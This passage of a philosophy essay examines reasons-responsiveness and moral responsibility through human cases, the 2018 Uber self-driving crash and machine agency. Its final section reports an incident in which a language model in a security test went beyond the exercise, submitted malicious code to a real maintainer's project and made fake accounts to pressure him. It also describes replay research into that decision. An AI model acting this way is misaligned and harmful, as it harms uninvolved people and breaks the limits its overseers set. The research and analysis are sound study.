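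Their other example is Barry, who is fond of coffee but not addicted to it. He is a terrible friend, so he would have finished his cup even if a friend had needed saving. He is also a show-off, so he would have turned down an offer of £100 to leave it. He doesn't care about hygiene, so dirt in the cup wouldn't have put him off. A coffee addict would ignore the same three reasons, but Barry seems to drink his coffee freely.

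### Why these pairs are harder

The ordinary concertgoer and the strange one would have behaved differently at $6 million. Viktor and Anton might never behave differently, but they differ in what they recognise as a reason. We can remove even this difference between the captain and the rescuer by supposing that the rescuer's compulsion also clouds his judgement, so that neither would ever think the risk too great. No rule for scoring profiles can then separate them, whether it is based on the nearest response, the share of scenarios with a response or an understandable pattern.

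Sartorio's theory, on which a free agent acts partly because sufficient reasons to refrain are absent, has the same difficulty. Nobody offered the addict £100 to leave his coffee, but the lack of an offer didn't help cause him to drink it, since he would have drunk it even if someone had. The same is true of Barry. Sartorio could reply that Barry is sensitive to enough other reasons, but then an addict sensitive to those same reasons would be free too. Kaiserman and Kodsi think two people could be insensitive to exactly the same reasons, one because of an addiction and the other because of a peculiar character.

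Perhaps £100 isn't a sufficient reason for Barry. Kaiserman and Kodsi show why the word "sufficient" matters with the case of Anne. Somebody trustworthy offers her a billion pounds to eat a tasty apple. She would ignore an offer of £100 not to eat it, but this doesn't suggest that she is compelled, because £100 is a poor reason to give up a billion. Barry might likewise think £100 a poor reason to give up a chance to show off. But if a reason is sufficient only when the agent regards it as sufficient, an addict who is glad to be addicted also passes the test, because he never ignores a reason that he regards as sufficient.

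### Looking at more scenarios

Another possible answer is that the profiles don't match. Kaiserman and Kodsi say only that the captain and the rescuer might act alike in a variety of scenarios, so the two agents may act differently in others. The table adds some other scenarios, along with a second rescuer who is compelled to reach stranded comrades rather than to answer signals.

| Scenario | Captain | Rescuer who must answer signals | Rescuer who must reach comrades |
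|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier is stranded and calls for help | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| The same, but the risk is far too great | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| A beacon has fallen off a lorry, and everyone knows that nobody is near it | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| A soldier is stranded and his radio is broken | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Years of evidence show that the principle costs more lives than it saves | Gives up the principle and stays | Goes | Goes |

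The first rescuer differs from the captain when there is a signal but no soldier, or a soldier but no signal. The second rescuer differs from her only in the last row, and only if evidence could change her mind.

Kaiserman and Kodsi give a reason to resist the suspicion, which some people would have, that such a captain's principle had turned into a compulsion. In certain films, the hero can't act against his character however high the stakes are, and the point is to show what kind of person he is, whether or not he does the right thing. When Gary Cooper's character in *High Noon* says, "I've got to, that's the whole thing," few viewers would take this as an excuse.

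Barry's match with the addict is less robust. If somebody offered him the £100 in private, he would presumably take it, since he would have no audience to impress. We could add that he enjoys telling people about offers he has refused, but he would then need another quirk to make him ignore a doctor's warning, and another for a fire. The more reasons he has to ignore, the less he looks like someone merely fond of coffee. If nothing could make him put the cup down, it is no longer clear that he isn't addicted.

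This answer works against Barry and the first rescuer. But finding a scenario in which two people differ doesn't explain why the difference matters. The fallen beacon seems important because the captain's and the first rescuer's reactions to it suggest that she goes for the soldier's sake, while he or she goes because of the signal. Their reactions are evidence of what moved them in the actual rescue. If so, what moved them makes the difference to their responsibility, and two people could differ in what moved them even if no further scenario revealed it.

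### Different mechanisms

Kaiserman and Kodsi think Fischer and Ravizza are better placed than Sartorio to deal with these cases, because they can hold that the captain and the rescuer acted from different kinds of mechanism.

Two agents with matching profiles do the same things in every scenario, but their mechanisms can still differ in responsiveness because different scenarios are relevant to each mechanism. Suppose that the captain and the second rescuer each order supplies every week and change the order when prices rise. If the captain decided on the rescue by the same kind of deliberation that she uses for supplies, her sensible ordering shows that this mechanism responds to reasons. The rescuer orders just as sensibly, but his compulsion has nothing to do with supplies, so his ordering doesn't show whether the mechanism behind the rescue responds to reasons.

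This solution is elegant, but it depends on how we describe the mechanisms. Suppose a radio operator reports at noon that a soldier is stranded across a river, and the captain turns the convoy round. On another day, the second rescuer does the same. We can describe what led to each decision in more or less detail.

| The captain's mechanism | The rescuer's mechanism | Reasons to do otherwise to which it responds |
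|---|---|---|
| Hearing this report at noon and turning round | Hearing this report at noon and turning round | None, since it operates only when the convoy turns round |
| Acting on the principle of leaving no one behind | Acting on the compulsion to reach comrades | News that the soldier is already safe, but no risk or order |
| Deciding where the convoy should go | Deciding where the convoy should go | Floods, fuel and orders, as long as nobody is stranded |
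| Practical reasoning | Practical reasoning | Nearly any good reason, on some occasion |

Within each row, the two mechanisms respond to the same reasons. Neither person is responsible on the finest description, and both are on the coarsest. To get the intuitive result, Fischer and Ravizza must describe the captain's mechanism as practical reasoning and the rescuer's as a compulsion. Most people would describe them this way, but perhaps only because they already think that compulsions, unlike principles, excuse people. Heering made a similar complaint about treating Razvan's jealousy as a separate mechanism.

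In their replies to critics, Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no well-developed theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They rely on intuitive and natural ways of doing so, try to be consistent, and invite readers to judge their overall theory by how well it resolves difficult cases. This is a reasonable defense of a theory that already gives clear results, but it is less helpful here, because the theory gives no result about the captain until somebody chooses how to describe his mechanism.

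One could look for independent grounds by imagining a drug that suppresses the first rescuer's compulsion and leaves the rest of his thinking unchanged. If he knew all along that he should ignore empty beacons, he would now do so. This suggests that the compulsion was separate from his deliberation, since it worked against his judgement and he can judge well without it. Removing the captain's principle, however, would change her judgement, because the principle is part of how she decides what she ought to do. But the test fails if the compulsion clouds the rescuer's judgement, as we supposed in order to make the profiles match, because removing it would then also change what he thinks he ought to do.

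Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own, so two people can be equally responsive to reasons when only one of them is responsible. In an example they discuss with Michael Bratman, scientists secretly give Judith, a peaceful woman, a very strong urge to hit her friend. She could resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, but there is no such threat, and she attacks her friend when they meet for coffee. Bratman thinks she is culpable because the urge was resistible. Fischer and Ravizza answer that she isn't even responsible, though Fred the agoraphobic is, because his phobia can have developed in a way that makes the mechanism his own.

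The same reasoning would excuse the rescuer if scientists had implanted his compulsion. But if it developed in the ordinary way, perhaps after he failed to save somebody, it is as much his own as Fred's phobia is Fred's. Fischer and Ravizza then have no reason based on ownership to treat him differently from the captain.

### Agents instead of mechanisms

Mechanisms are so hard to tell apart that a theory without them is appealing. R. Jay Wallace complained in 1997 that a theory about mechanisms makes the person seem to "drop out of view", although people are what we hold responsible. Fischer replied that the person is still the one responsible, partly because of how his own mechanism works. McKenna, in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms*, develops an agent-based alternative that makes responsiveness a property of the whole agent.

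Any theory of this kind has to explain why Jones is responsible in Frankfurt's story, although Black's presence seems to make him unresponsive to reasons. Carl Ginet suggested that we consider the agent with the dispositions he actually had when he acted, not those he would have had if Black had taken over. With his actual dispositions, Jones would have recognised and reacted to a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer calls this idea subtle and suggestive, but worries that we would need a way to say which features belong to the agent as he actually was, just as we needed a way to say which belong to his mechanism.

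The captain and the rescuer show that Fischer's worry is justified. As they actually were, both would have gone back whatever the risk, and both would have changed the order for supplies when prices rose. Both therefore fail a test of whether they respond to reasons against a rescue and pass a test of whether they respond to reasons in general. Fischer and Ravizza could at least appeal to mechanisms to say that different scenarios count for different people. A theory that considers only what whole agents would recognise and do has to give the same verdict on two people with the same profile.

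An agent-based theory could avoid this by appealing to what explains the profile. Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and others compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. Thick packing keeps a glass from breaking when someone drops it, but it only masks the glass's fragility. Fara thinks that Black likewise masks Jones's ability to do otherwise without removing it. Perhaps the compulsion masks the rescuer's ability to weigh risks. If so, the compulsion would excuse him because it produced the rescue, whereas Black did nothing and so doesn't excuse Jones.

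This describes well how many people see compulsions, but it assumes that the compulsion masks the rescuer's ability, while the captain's principle is part of how she exercises hers. If her principle also prevents her from taking any risk seriously, one could say that it masks her ability too. Even without the word "mechanism", we still have to distinguish between what prevents a person from deciding well and what merely leads her to decide as she does.

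### Character and values

Kaiserman and Kodsi suggest that the captain differs from the rescuer because her decision and reasoning reflect her character in a way that a compulsion doesn't. They describe her commitment, in a phrase from Bernard Williams, as "an expression of the moral life". Several theories develop this kind of idea. Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. Gary Watson suggested a few years later that freedom depends instead on whether the action comes from her values, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing. Philosophers call such views mesh theories, because they require different parts of a person's mind to fit together.

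Mesh theories give the right result about a rescuer who hates his compulsion. He wants to be rid of it and would rather finish the mission, while the captain endorses her desire to go back. This result doesn't depend on comparing other scenarios or identifying a mechanism.

The harder case is a rescuer who is proud of his compulsion. He is like Frankfurt's willing addict, who wouldn't want to be free of his addiction. Frankfurt accepted that a willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have refrained. That seems right if the rescuer went back because he wanted to save the soldier, and the compulsion would have taken over only if he had wavered. The compulsion would then resemble Black. But if the compulsion moved him and he was merely pleased about it, his approval made no difference. The difficulty is telling whether his reasons produced the rescue.

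Fischer and Ravizza object instead that somebody could install the whole arrangement of desires. In their example, a surgeon secretly operates on Mary, who has always supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Afterwards she strongly opposes it, endorses her new attitude, and would still change her mind if she recognised good reasons to. They think she isn't responsible for acting on the new attitude until she has taken responsibility for her new way of thinking, which she might do quite soon. Bratman is less sure about such cases, because the surgeon may have acted wrongly and still created a responsible agent.

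If a surgeon had installed the captain's principle the night before the rescue, many people would hesitate to blame her. Her decision would reflect the character she had that day, but she would have had no part in forming that character. This suggests that history matters, though it can't be the whole difference between her and the rescuer, since an ordinary upbringing may have given her the principle and him the compulsion.

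Character is also too narrow a basis for responsibility. Suppose the captain panics one day and leaves a wounded soldier behind, against everything she values. Neither she nor anyone else would think the decision reflects her character, but she would still blame herself for it. A mesh theorist could answer that her fear is part of her character too, but would then have to explain why the rescuer's compulsion isn't part of his.

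McKenna and Chad Van Schoelandt try to combine mesh theories with reasons-responsive theories. According to a review of *Agency, Freedom, and Moral Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they regard mesh theories as "inwardly directed" because these capture something important about a free agent's psychology, and reasons-responsive theories as "outwardly directed" because these better identify which actions are free. The reviewer notes that they don't address a possible conflict between theories of responsiveness that depend on the agent's history and mesh theories that consider only the moment of action.

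A combined theory would excuse the rescuer who hates his compulsion, because he fails the inward part. The proud rescuer passes the inward part, and he also passes the outward part if we count his orders for supplies among his responses. If we count only his responses to the dangers of a rescue, he fails the outward part, but so does the captain.

### What the rescue expresses

Quality-of-will accounts don't require a person to endorse what moves her. A captain might conclude that she ought to continue the mission, but turn back because she can't bear to leave the soldier. She acts against her own judgement, so on Watson's view she looks rather like the unwilling rescuer. Nomy Arpaly, who bases praise and blame on how much moral concern an action shows, could still give her credit for caring about him. This seems the better verdict, because acting against her judgement doesn't make what she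 does for the soldier any less kind.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, offer a precise version for blame. Roughly, a person is blameworthy for doing one thing rather than another if what she did was worse in some respect and her poor quality of will about that respect caused her to do it. In their main example, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them, and the husband dies of a heart attack. Suzy is to blame for breaking the window and upsetting the couple but, if she cared as she should about whether anyone died, not for the death.

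Suppose that six other soldiers die because the convoy turned back. On this view, if the rescuer cared about the six as much as he should have, his will was not poor in the relevant respect and he isn't to blame. We don't have to ask what else he would have responded to, which is an advantage over the theories that depend on scenarios or mechanisms.

But even if the rescuer cared nothing for the six, Gunnemyr and Touborg can excuse him for turning back as long as his indifference didn't cause it. On their account, a cause must be connected to its effect by a genuine process, and the security of the effect must depend on the cause, which roughly means that the cause must affect how easily the effect could have failed to happen. The rescuer would have turned back just as surely if he had been fond of all six, so the security of his turning back doesn't seem to depend on his indifference.

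But the captain can offer the same excuse. She too might have been fond of the six, grieved for them in advance and still gone back. If we want to blame her, we must mean something more by "caring", such as giving people's lives their proper weight in deciding what to do. She would have stayed if she had cared in this sense, but so would the rescuer. The natural reply is that his compulsion left him unable to give the six lives their proper weight, whereas the captain was able to and didn't. That may be true, but it is a claim about their capacity to respond to reasons.

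So quality of will can excuse a caring rescuer without relying on responsiveness, but it apparently can't excuse a callous one that way. Its defenders could say that they need only a fact about what actually moved him, not facts about what he would have done in other situations. This would bring them close to Heering's view of what it is to respond to a reason. They would still be relying on responsiveness, though of a different kind from Fischer and Ravizza's.

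Quality of will also helps little with Barry's case. He would have neglected a friend for his coffee, but no friend needed him, so drinking it wronged nobody. Neither he nor the addict is to blame for anything that morning. If Barry drinks more freely than the addict, the difference is one of control rather than blame, so an account of ill will doesn't cover it.

What each person does after the convoy crosses the river may show more about their will than another list of imagined dangers. The captain sees to the soldier's wounds and sends for a doctor. The first rescuer may lose interest when the radio goes quiet. The second stays with the soldier, keeps him warm and asks about him for weeks afterwards. But the more the second rescuer's compulsion makes him do for the soldier's sake, the harder it is to deny that he cares about the soldier, and the less obvious it is that he should be excused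 when the captain is not.

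## A self-driving car that was not built to expect jaywalkers

The captain and the rescuers are people, and the doubts about them concern a single decision, but we can doubt whether a machine meets any of the conditions for responsibility. A test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a good example because investigators published a timeline, precise to fractions of a second, of how its software had classified her.

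### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, at a place with no crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, using software that Uber's self-driving division had installed and was still developing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

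The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, used the car's records to work out what had happened. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. The software then predicted where the object would go, using the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was usually to continue in its lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

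| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
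| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. The software planned to steer round the object 1.5 seconds before the impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of such an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the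 car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber had not built the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

### What the software registered

The software detected an object on the road 5.6 seconds before the impact and a bicycle in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before it, but it never identified a person crossing the road. A human driver who honestly mistook Herzberg for a parked car might be excused for ignorance, regardless of his self-control. Fischer and Ravizza could excuse him for the same reason they can excuse Adam, who didn't know that his question would hurt his friend.

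The software could have predicted the path of somebody crossing at that spot, whereas Tony could never have seen your pain as a reason. If Herzberg had been walking without a bicycle, the software might have classified her steadily as a pedestrian and predicted that she would step in front of the car. In that respect it is more like Razvan, whose blindness depended on the tilt of his wife's head, although its design left out a whole group of people, much as Tony's blindness left out one person's pain. An analogue of Todd and Tognazzini's added condition, which requires one scenario in which the agent recognises the actual reason, would probably not rule out the software.

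It is harder to say how often the software would have succeeded. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. According to the NTSB, Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and the car didn't hit a pedestrian in any of them. But this record doesn't show how often the software avoided a jaywalker and how often an operator did so by braking.

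Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and prevented the collision. This is good evidence that the crash was avoidable, but poor evidence of what the original software could do. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the mechanism fixed, and Uber had changed how the software interpreted sensor data and predicted people's paths. Similarly, if a surgeon could give Tony the ability to recognise your pain, it would not follow that he already has it.

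### A reason or a matching feature

Even a car that detected every jaywalker might not be responding to reasons. A fire is usually a reason to spray water, but a sprinkler responds only to the heat that accompanies it. To respond to the fire *as* a reason, an agent would have to grasp something that counts in favour of spraying, such as the danger to the people inside, and act because of it.

One way to tell the two apart is to find a situation where the feature or the reason is present without the other, as with the fallen beacon and the rescuer who must answer signals. Uber's braking rule creates such a situation. The car would brake hard if this could prevent a collision, but not if it could only make the collision less severe. Yet the main reason to brake for a pedestrian is that she will get hurt, and this reason remains when it is too late to miss her, because a slower car would hurt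 her less.

A rough calculation shows what was at stake. The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres before the point of impact. Uber's limit on automatic braking was 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from then on would have cut the speed at impact to about √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, instead of 39. (Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit the figure is nearer 35 mph, so the car would have needed a looser limit to make much difference.)

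A human driver who braked hard for people he could avoid, but not for people he was sure to hit, would show a pattern at least as strange as that of the concertgoer who balks at $5 million and pays $6 million. Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer could learn from Uber's engineers why they had built in the pause, but this would explain the engineers' choices without showing that the car had weighed anything.

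After the crash, Uber removed the pause and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. These changes brought the car's responses closer to those of a considerate driver. But engineers could keep adding such rules, and bring the responses closer still, without giving the software any grasp of why injuries matter.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block took this possibility to its limit by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written down by its programmers. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, but Block argued that the only intelligence on display would be the programmers'. Nobody could build such a machine, because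 if a person could choose among just 1,000 remarks at each turn, ten turns would require 10³⁰ conversations. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, since his point was that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Block's example is about intelligence, but it can be extended to responsibility. A car could have a table that lists every possible sequence of sensor readings and, beside each, what a conscientious driver would do. The car's actions would match the driver's in every scenario, including those where a collision is unavoidable. Clause 4 of Fischer and Ravizza's standard requires the car to brake for the reason that somebody might get hurt, but it would brake only because the table contained an instruction to brake. The people who filled in the table would have recognised the reasons, perhaps years earlier.

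This case is clearer than those of the captain and the rescuer. People can disagree about whether a compulsion is part of a person's practical reasoning, but looking up an entry involves no weighing of reasons. The case doesn't settle what to say about real driving software, which calculates predictions from general rules and can handle situations that nobody listed.

Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) describes a device similar to Block's but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The Moral Decision Machine has a database of situations in which people made moral decisions. In a new situation, it finds a recorded one that is the same in all relevant respects and does what the person did. In a hostage negotiation, for example, it copies a negotiator who handled a similar crisis. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do. Its reliance on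 human judgement doesn't rule this out, because people can rely on a calculator and still act on reasons, and the database is as much a part of the machine as a brain is part of a person.

Deciding which differences between situations matter is the hardest part of the task, and the comparison with a calculator leaves it out. Gudmunsen says someone would have to set and refine the machine's margin of error, and suggests that a driver on the phone could count the same as any other distracted driver. Whoever decides this is making a moral judgement for the machine.

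The pattern of the machine's responses is also a problem. Gudmunsen allows that it might first copy a patient negotiator and then, when the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, copy an aggressive one who storms the building. He thinks this makes the machine erratic but still competent. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer might find each decision sensible but find no outlook that explains both, which would count against the machine under clause 2.

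### Moral reasons and ownership

Uber's car responded to positions, speeds and classes of object. The NTSB's description of its software includes nothing that represents harm as bad or treats people as owed consideration. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) uses a self-driving car that unintentionally kills a pedestrian as its example of a system that cannot reason morally but whose actions have ethical consequences. A car that calculates which of several crashes would do the least harm belongs to a different category in the paper, because its designers built ethical considerations into it.

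The Tempe car therefore fails clause 3, which requires receptivity to some moral reasons. Viktor the landlord fails it too, but he knows what other people would condemn. The car is more like the dog that responds to rewards and punishments, and probably falls short of the dog in other ways.

The mechanism was also not the car's own, because the car had never taken responsibility for acting from it. The software calculated the effects of steering and braking, but it had no beliefs about whether anyone could fairly resent it.

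The car would have had these two failures even if Uber had prepared its software for people who cross in the middle of the block. That preparation would have made the car much safer but no more responsible for what it did. We doubt that Tony is responsible for slapping you because of the gap in his sensitivity. The car's gap explains the death, but the car would not have been responsible even without it.

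### Whether any machine could qualify

A more capable system might not share these failings. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) argue in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* that nothing in the control condition rules out artificial systems in principle. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, which requires an agent to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond suitably. Human beings do this without a special detector for people in need. We recognise that a swimmer is drowning from her shouts and the movements of her arms, and a machine can detect those too. This counts against some people's suspicion that a machine could never detect such features.

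This works as an account of detection, but detection alone is too easy to achieve. For Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, a system detects something if one of its internal states correlates with it in the right way, and a sprinkler meets that standard. They accept that more may be necessary, in particular an awareness of reasons, which they discuss under the epistemic condition. Fischer and Ravizza already include something like this awareness in the control condition, because receptivity means recognising reasons *as* reasons.

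An agent must also be aware of what it is doing, what will follow, what else it could do, and whether the action is right or wrong. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think artificial systems can represent most of this. They say that representing right and wrong requires only a function that assigns a moral value to each combination of action and circumstances. Block's example makes this doubtful, since a long enough table would be such a function. Viktor also sorts actions into right and wrong quite accurately, without seeing why the wrong ones matter.

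They consider the objection that machines don't really understand what makes an action wrong. They reply that a system that can keep up an intelligible conversation, as they think a language model could already do in 2020, may be able to take part in moral exchanges. But Block's machine could also keep up a conversation, so the reply needs some account of how the system produces its answers.

They think the real difficulty is awareness of an action as one's own. They imagine Marta, who goes to the cinema without realising that she has COVID-19. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If Marta doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she still lacks the thought "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19", and they think she isn't responsible for going there with COVID-19. In another example, two robots know every impersonal fact about their room, including that one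 of them is beeping and the other is talking. Neither could work out from those facts alone which robot it is.

Philosophers disagree about what first-person thought requires. Some believe it requires conscious experience. If so, we are a long way from knowing whether a machine could have it. Sebastián has proposed elsewhere that the basic form of first-person thought depends on the role some states play in maintaining an organism, in which case a machine that maintained itself might have it. Others deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that if they are right, our reluctance to hold machines responsible may be unjustified.

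The Tempe car shows why the question is hard. Its software tracked the car's own position and compared it with the paths of other objects. This might count as a simple kind of first-person information, because it fed directly into the steering and the software never had to work out which vehicle it was controlling. But Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that a label attached only to oneself is enough, and the car's record of its own position might be no more than that. Even a first-person thought would not have given the car a reason to care about Herzberg. Their diagnosis may explain why people hesitate to hold very capable machines responsible, but this car lacks something more basic than self-awareness.

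### Design and manipulation

Another argument concerns the origin of a machine's aims. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that an intelligent machine may choose its actions, but points out that its designers determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. He concludes that the machine has the same excuse as a secretly manipulated person. Judith, whom scientists gave an urge to hit her friend, would be an example of such a person.

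The argument might seem to excuse companies as well, since their founders design them for a purpose. Courtenage replies that a company's decisions depend on its human members, who can choose freely, whereas a machine has no such members. He also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were so general that it left enough up to the machine. He calls this weak design but concedes that it may be impossible to say exactly what counts as weak.

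Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply to this kind of objection that people aren't the ultimate source of their actions either. Genes and upbringing shape everyone, yet most of us still hold people responsible. They think a modest degree of independence is enough, and that some systems have it because their designers don't fully determine what they will do. Their example is evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a solution and build on the more successful ones.

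Gudmunsen sets a stricter standard, arguing that an agent lacks autonomy if another agent is the causal source of its actions, as designers often are for machines. The Moral Decision Machine lacks autonomy because it always defers to people. So a machine can respond to moral reasons or be autonomous, but ordinary artificial systems don't combine the two. Gudmunsen thinks a designed machine could still be autonomous if its designer let random or evolutionary processes determine what it is like, and he considers evolution more promising.

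Removing the designer's influence does not clearly make an action the machine's own. Suppose the surgeon who gave Mary her new opposition to abortion had picked that opinion by rolling dice. Nobody would have chosen her opinion, but it would be no more hers than if the surgeon had chosen it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory handles this better because they ask whether Mary has since taken responsibility for her new way of thinking. On their view, a designed machine could in principle do the same, so its origin would not permanently disqualify it.

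The comparison with manipulation also fits some machines better than others. Manipulation excuses Judith because she is normally a responsible person. Uber's car, like a falling tree, was never a candidate for responsibility, so in Strawson's terms it is exempt rather than excused.

Whether a machine could become a candidate for moral responsibility may depend on how it learns. Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits, in which each performance repeats the last, from skills, in which a person learns from each performance and adjusts the next. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Victoria McGeer have argued that some learning systems have abilities that fall between the two. This seems a helpful way to think about a system that improves with feedback but depends on people to decide what counts as an improvement.

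On the evening of the crash, Uber's software was much closer to habit. It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A driver who had a near miss with a jaywalker would probably watch for the next one. McGeer and Pettit think that complaints from other people help maintain such abilities. The software improved too, but only because engineers rewrote it after the company reviewed its procedures, and any complaint had to go to the engineers.

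### Who can answer for the death

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an artificial system causes harm and neither it nor any person is responsible. Gudmunsen gives the risk of such gaps as one reason against building advanced systems that cannot be responsible themselves. The worry is most serious for systems that learn, because their programmers may not know which rules the systems are following.

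Several people could be held responsible for the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. However, the agency doesn't assign blame, so its finding doesn't settle what anyone deserves.

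The investigators also found that people are generally very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that operators become less attentive when a system is reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her situation therefore made it harder for her to respond to reasons, much as being rushed did for the seminary students. But she brought a distraction, against company rules, so she had more control over her situation than they did.

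Uber had made the operator's job harder by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It also rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. It had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

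Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Sheila Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case against the company, found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no reasons. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

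Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber laid Vasquez off when it closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

The decision not to prosecute Uber doesn't settle whether the company, or people within it, were morally responsible. On Courtenage's view, a company can be responsible because its decisions depend on its members' judgement, as Uber's decisions about braking and staffing did. Uber was already training its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the software had failed in a way that nobody at the company could have expected.

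## A language-model agent in a 2026 security test

Uber's software never identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A language model, however, can describe in detail whom an action would hurt and why that would be wrong, so it is less obvious that such a system fails to respond to reasons. In July 2026, a language model attacked a stranger's software project during a security test. Researchers later reran the decision hundreds of times with different facts, so they could observe what the model did in many scenarios where they would mostly have to guess what a human agent would have done.

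### The incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into computer systems. In an exercise called capture the flag, a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off.

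Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had not found a way into the network. It searched the public internet, came across a small software project that loosely matched the theme of the exercise, and began to treat the project's maintainer as a way in. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI says the attack caused no real-world harm.

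Anthropic counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the most severe behaviour came from Mythos 5.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the case resembles Adam's, who didn't know that his question would hurt his friend, and the control condition has little relevance. The replays partly tested whether the mistake was honest.

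### Rerunning the decision

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically condenses its progress into a summary and continues from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people", then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

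The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of its actions, so the replays couldn't hurt anyone. They ran 25 replays for each even number of clarifications from zero to 16, or 225 per model. A replay counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

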